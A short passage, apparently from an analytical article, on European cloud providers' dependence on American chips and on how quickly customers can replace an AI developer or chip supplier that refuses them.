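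A European provider would also depend on American suppliers. OVHcloud in France and Stackit in Germany can keep their customers' files out of American hands, but their AI services run largely on Nvidia's chips. An American export rule could stop new deliveries, although it couldn't switch off the machines already in their data centres.

How quickly customers can replace a supplier that refuses them seems to depend on what it supplies. The Pentagon went from one AI company with clearance for confidential work to agreements with seven in a few months, because several developers already had comparable models. Chinese chipmakers remain far behind Nvidia after four years of export controls. A model developer that refuses a large customer may therefore have leverage only once, while a supplier like ASML could probably refuse several times before its customers found a substitute.
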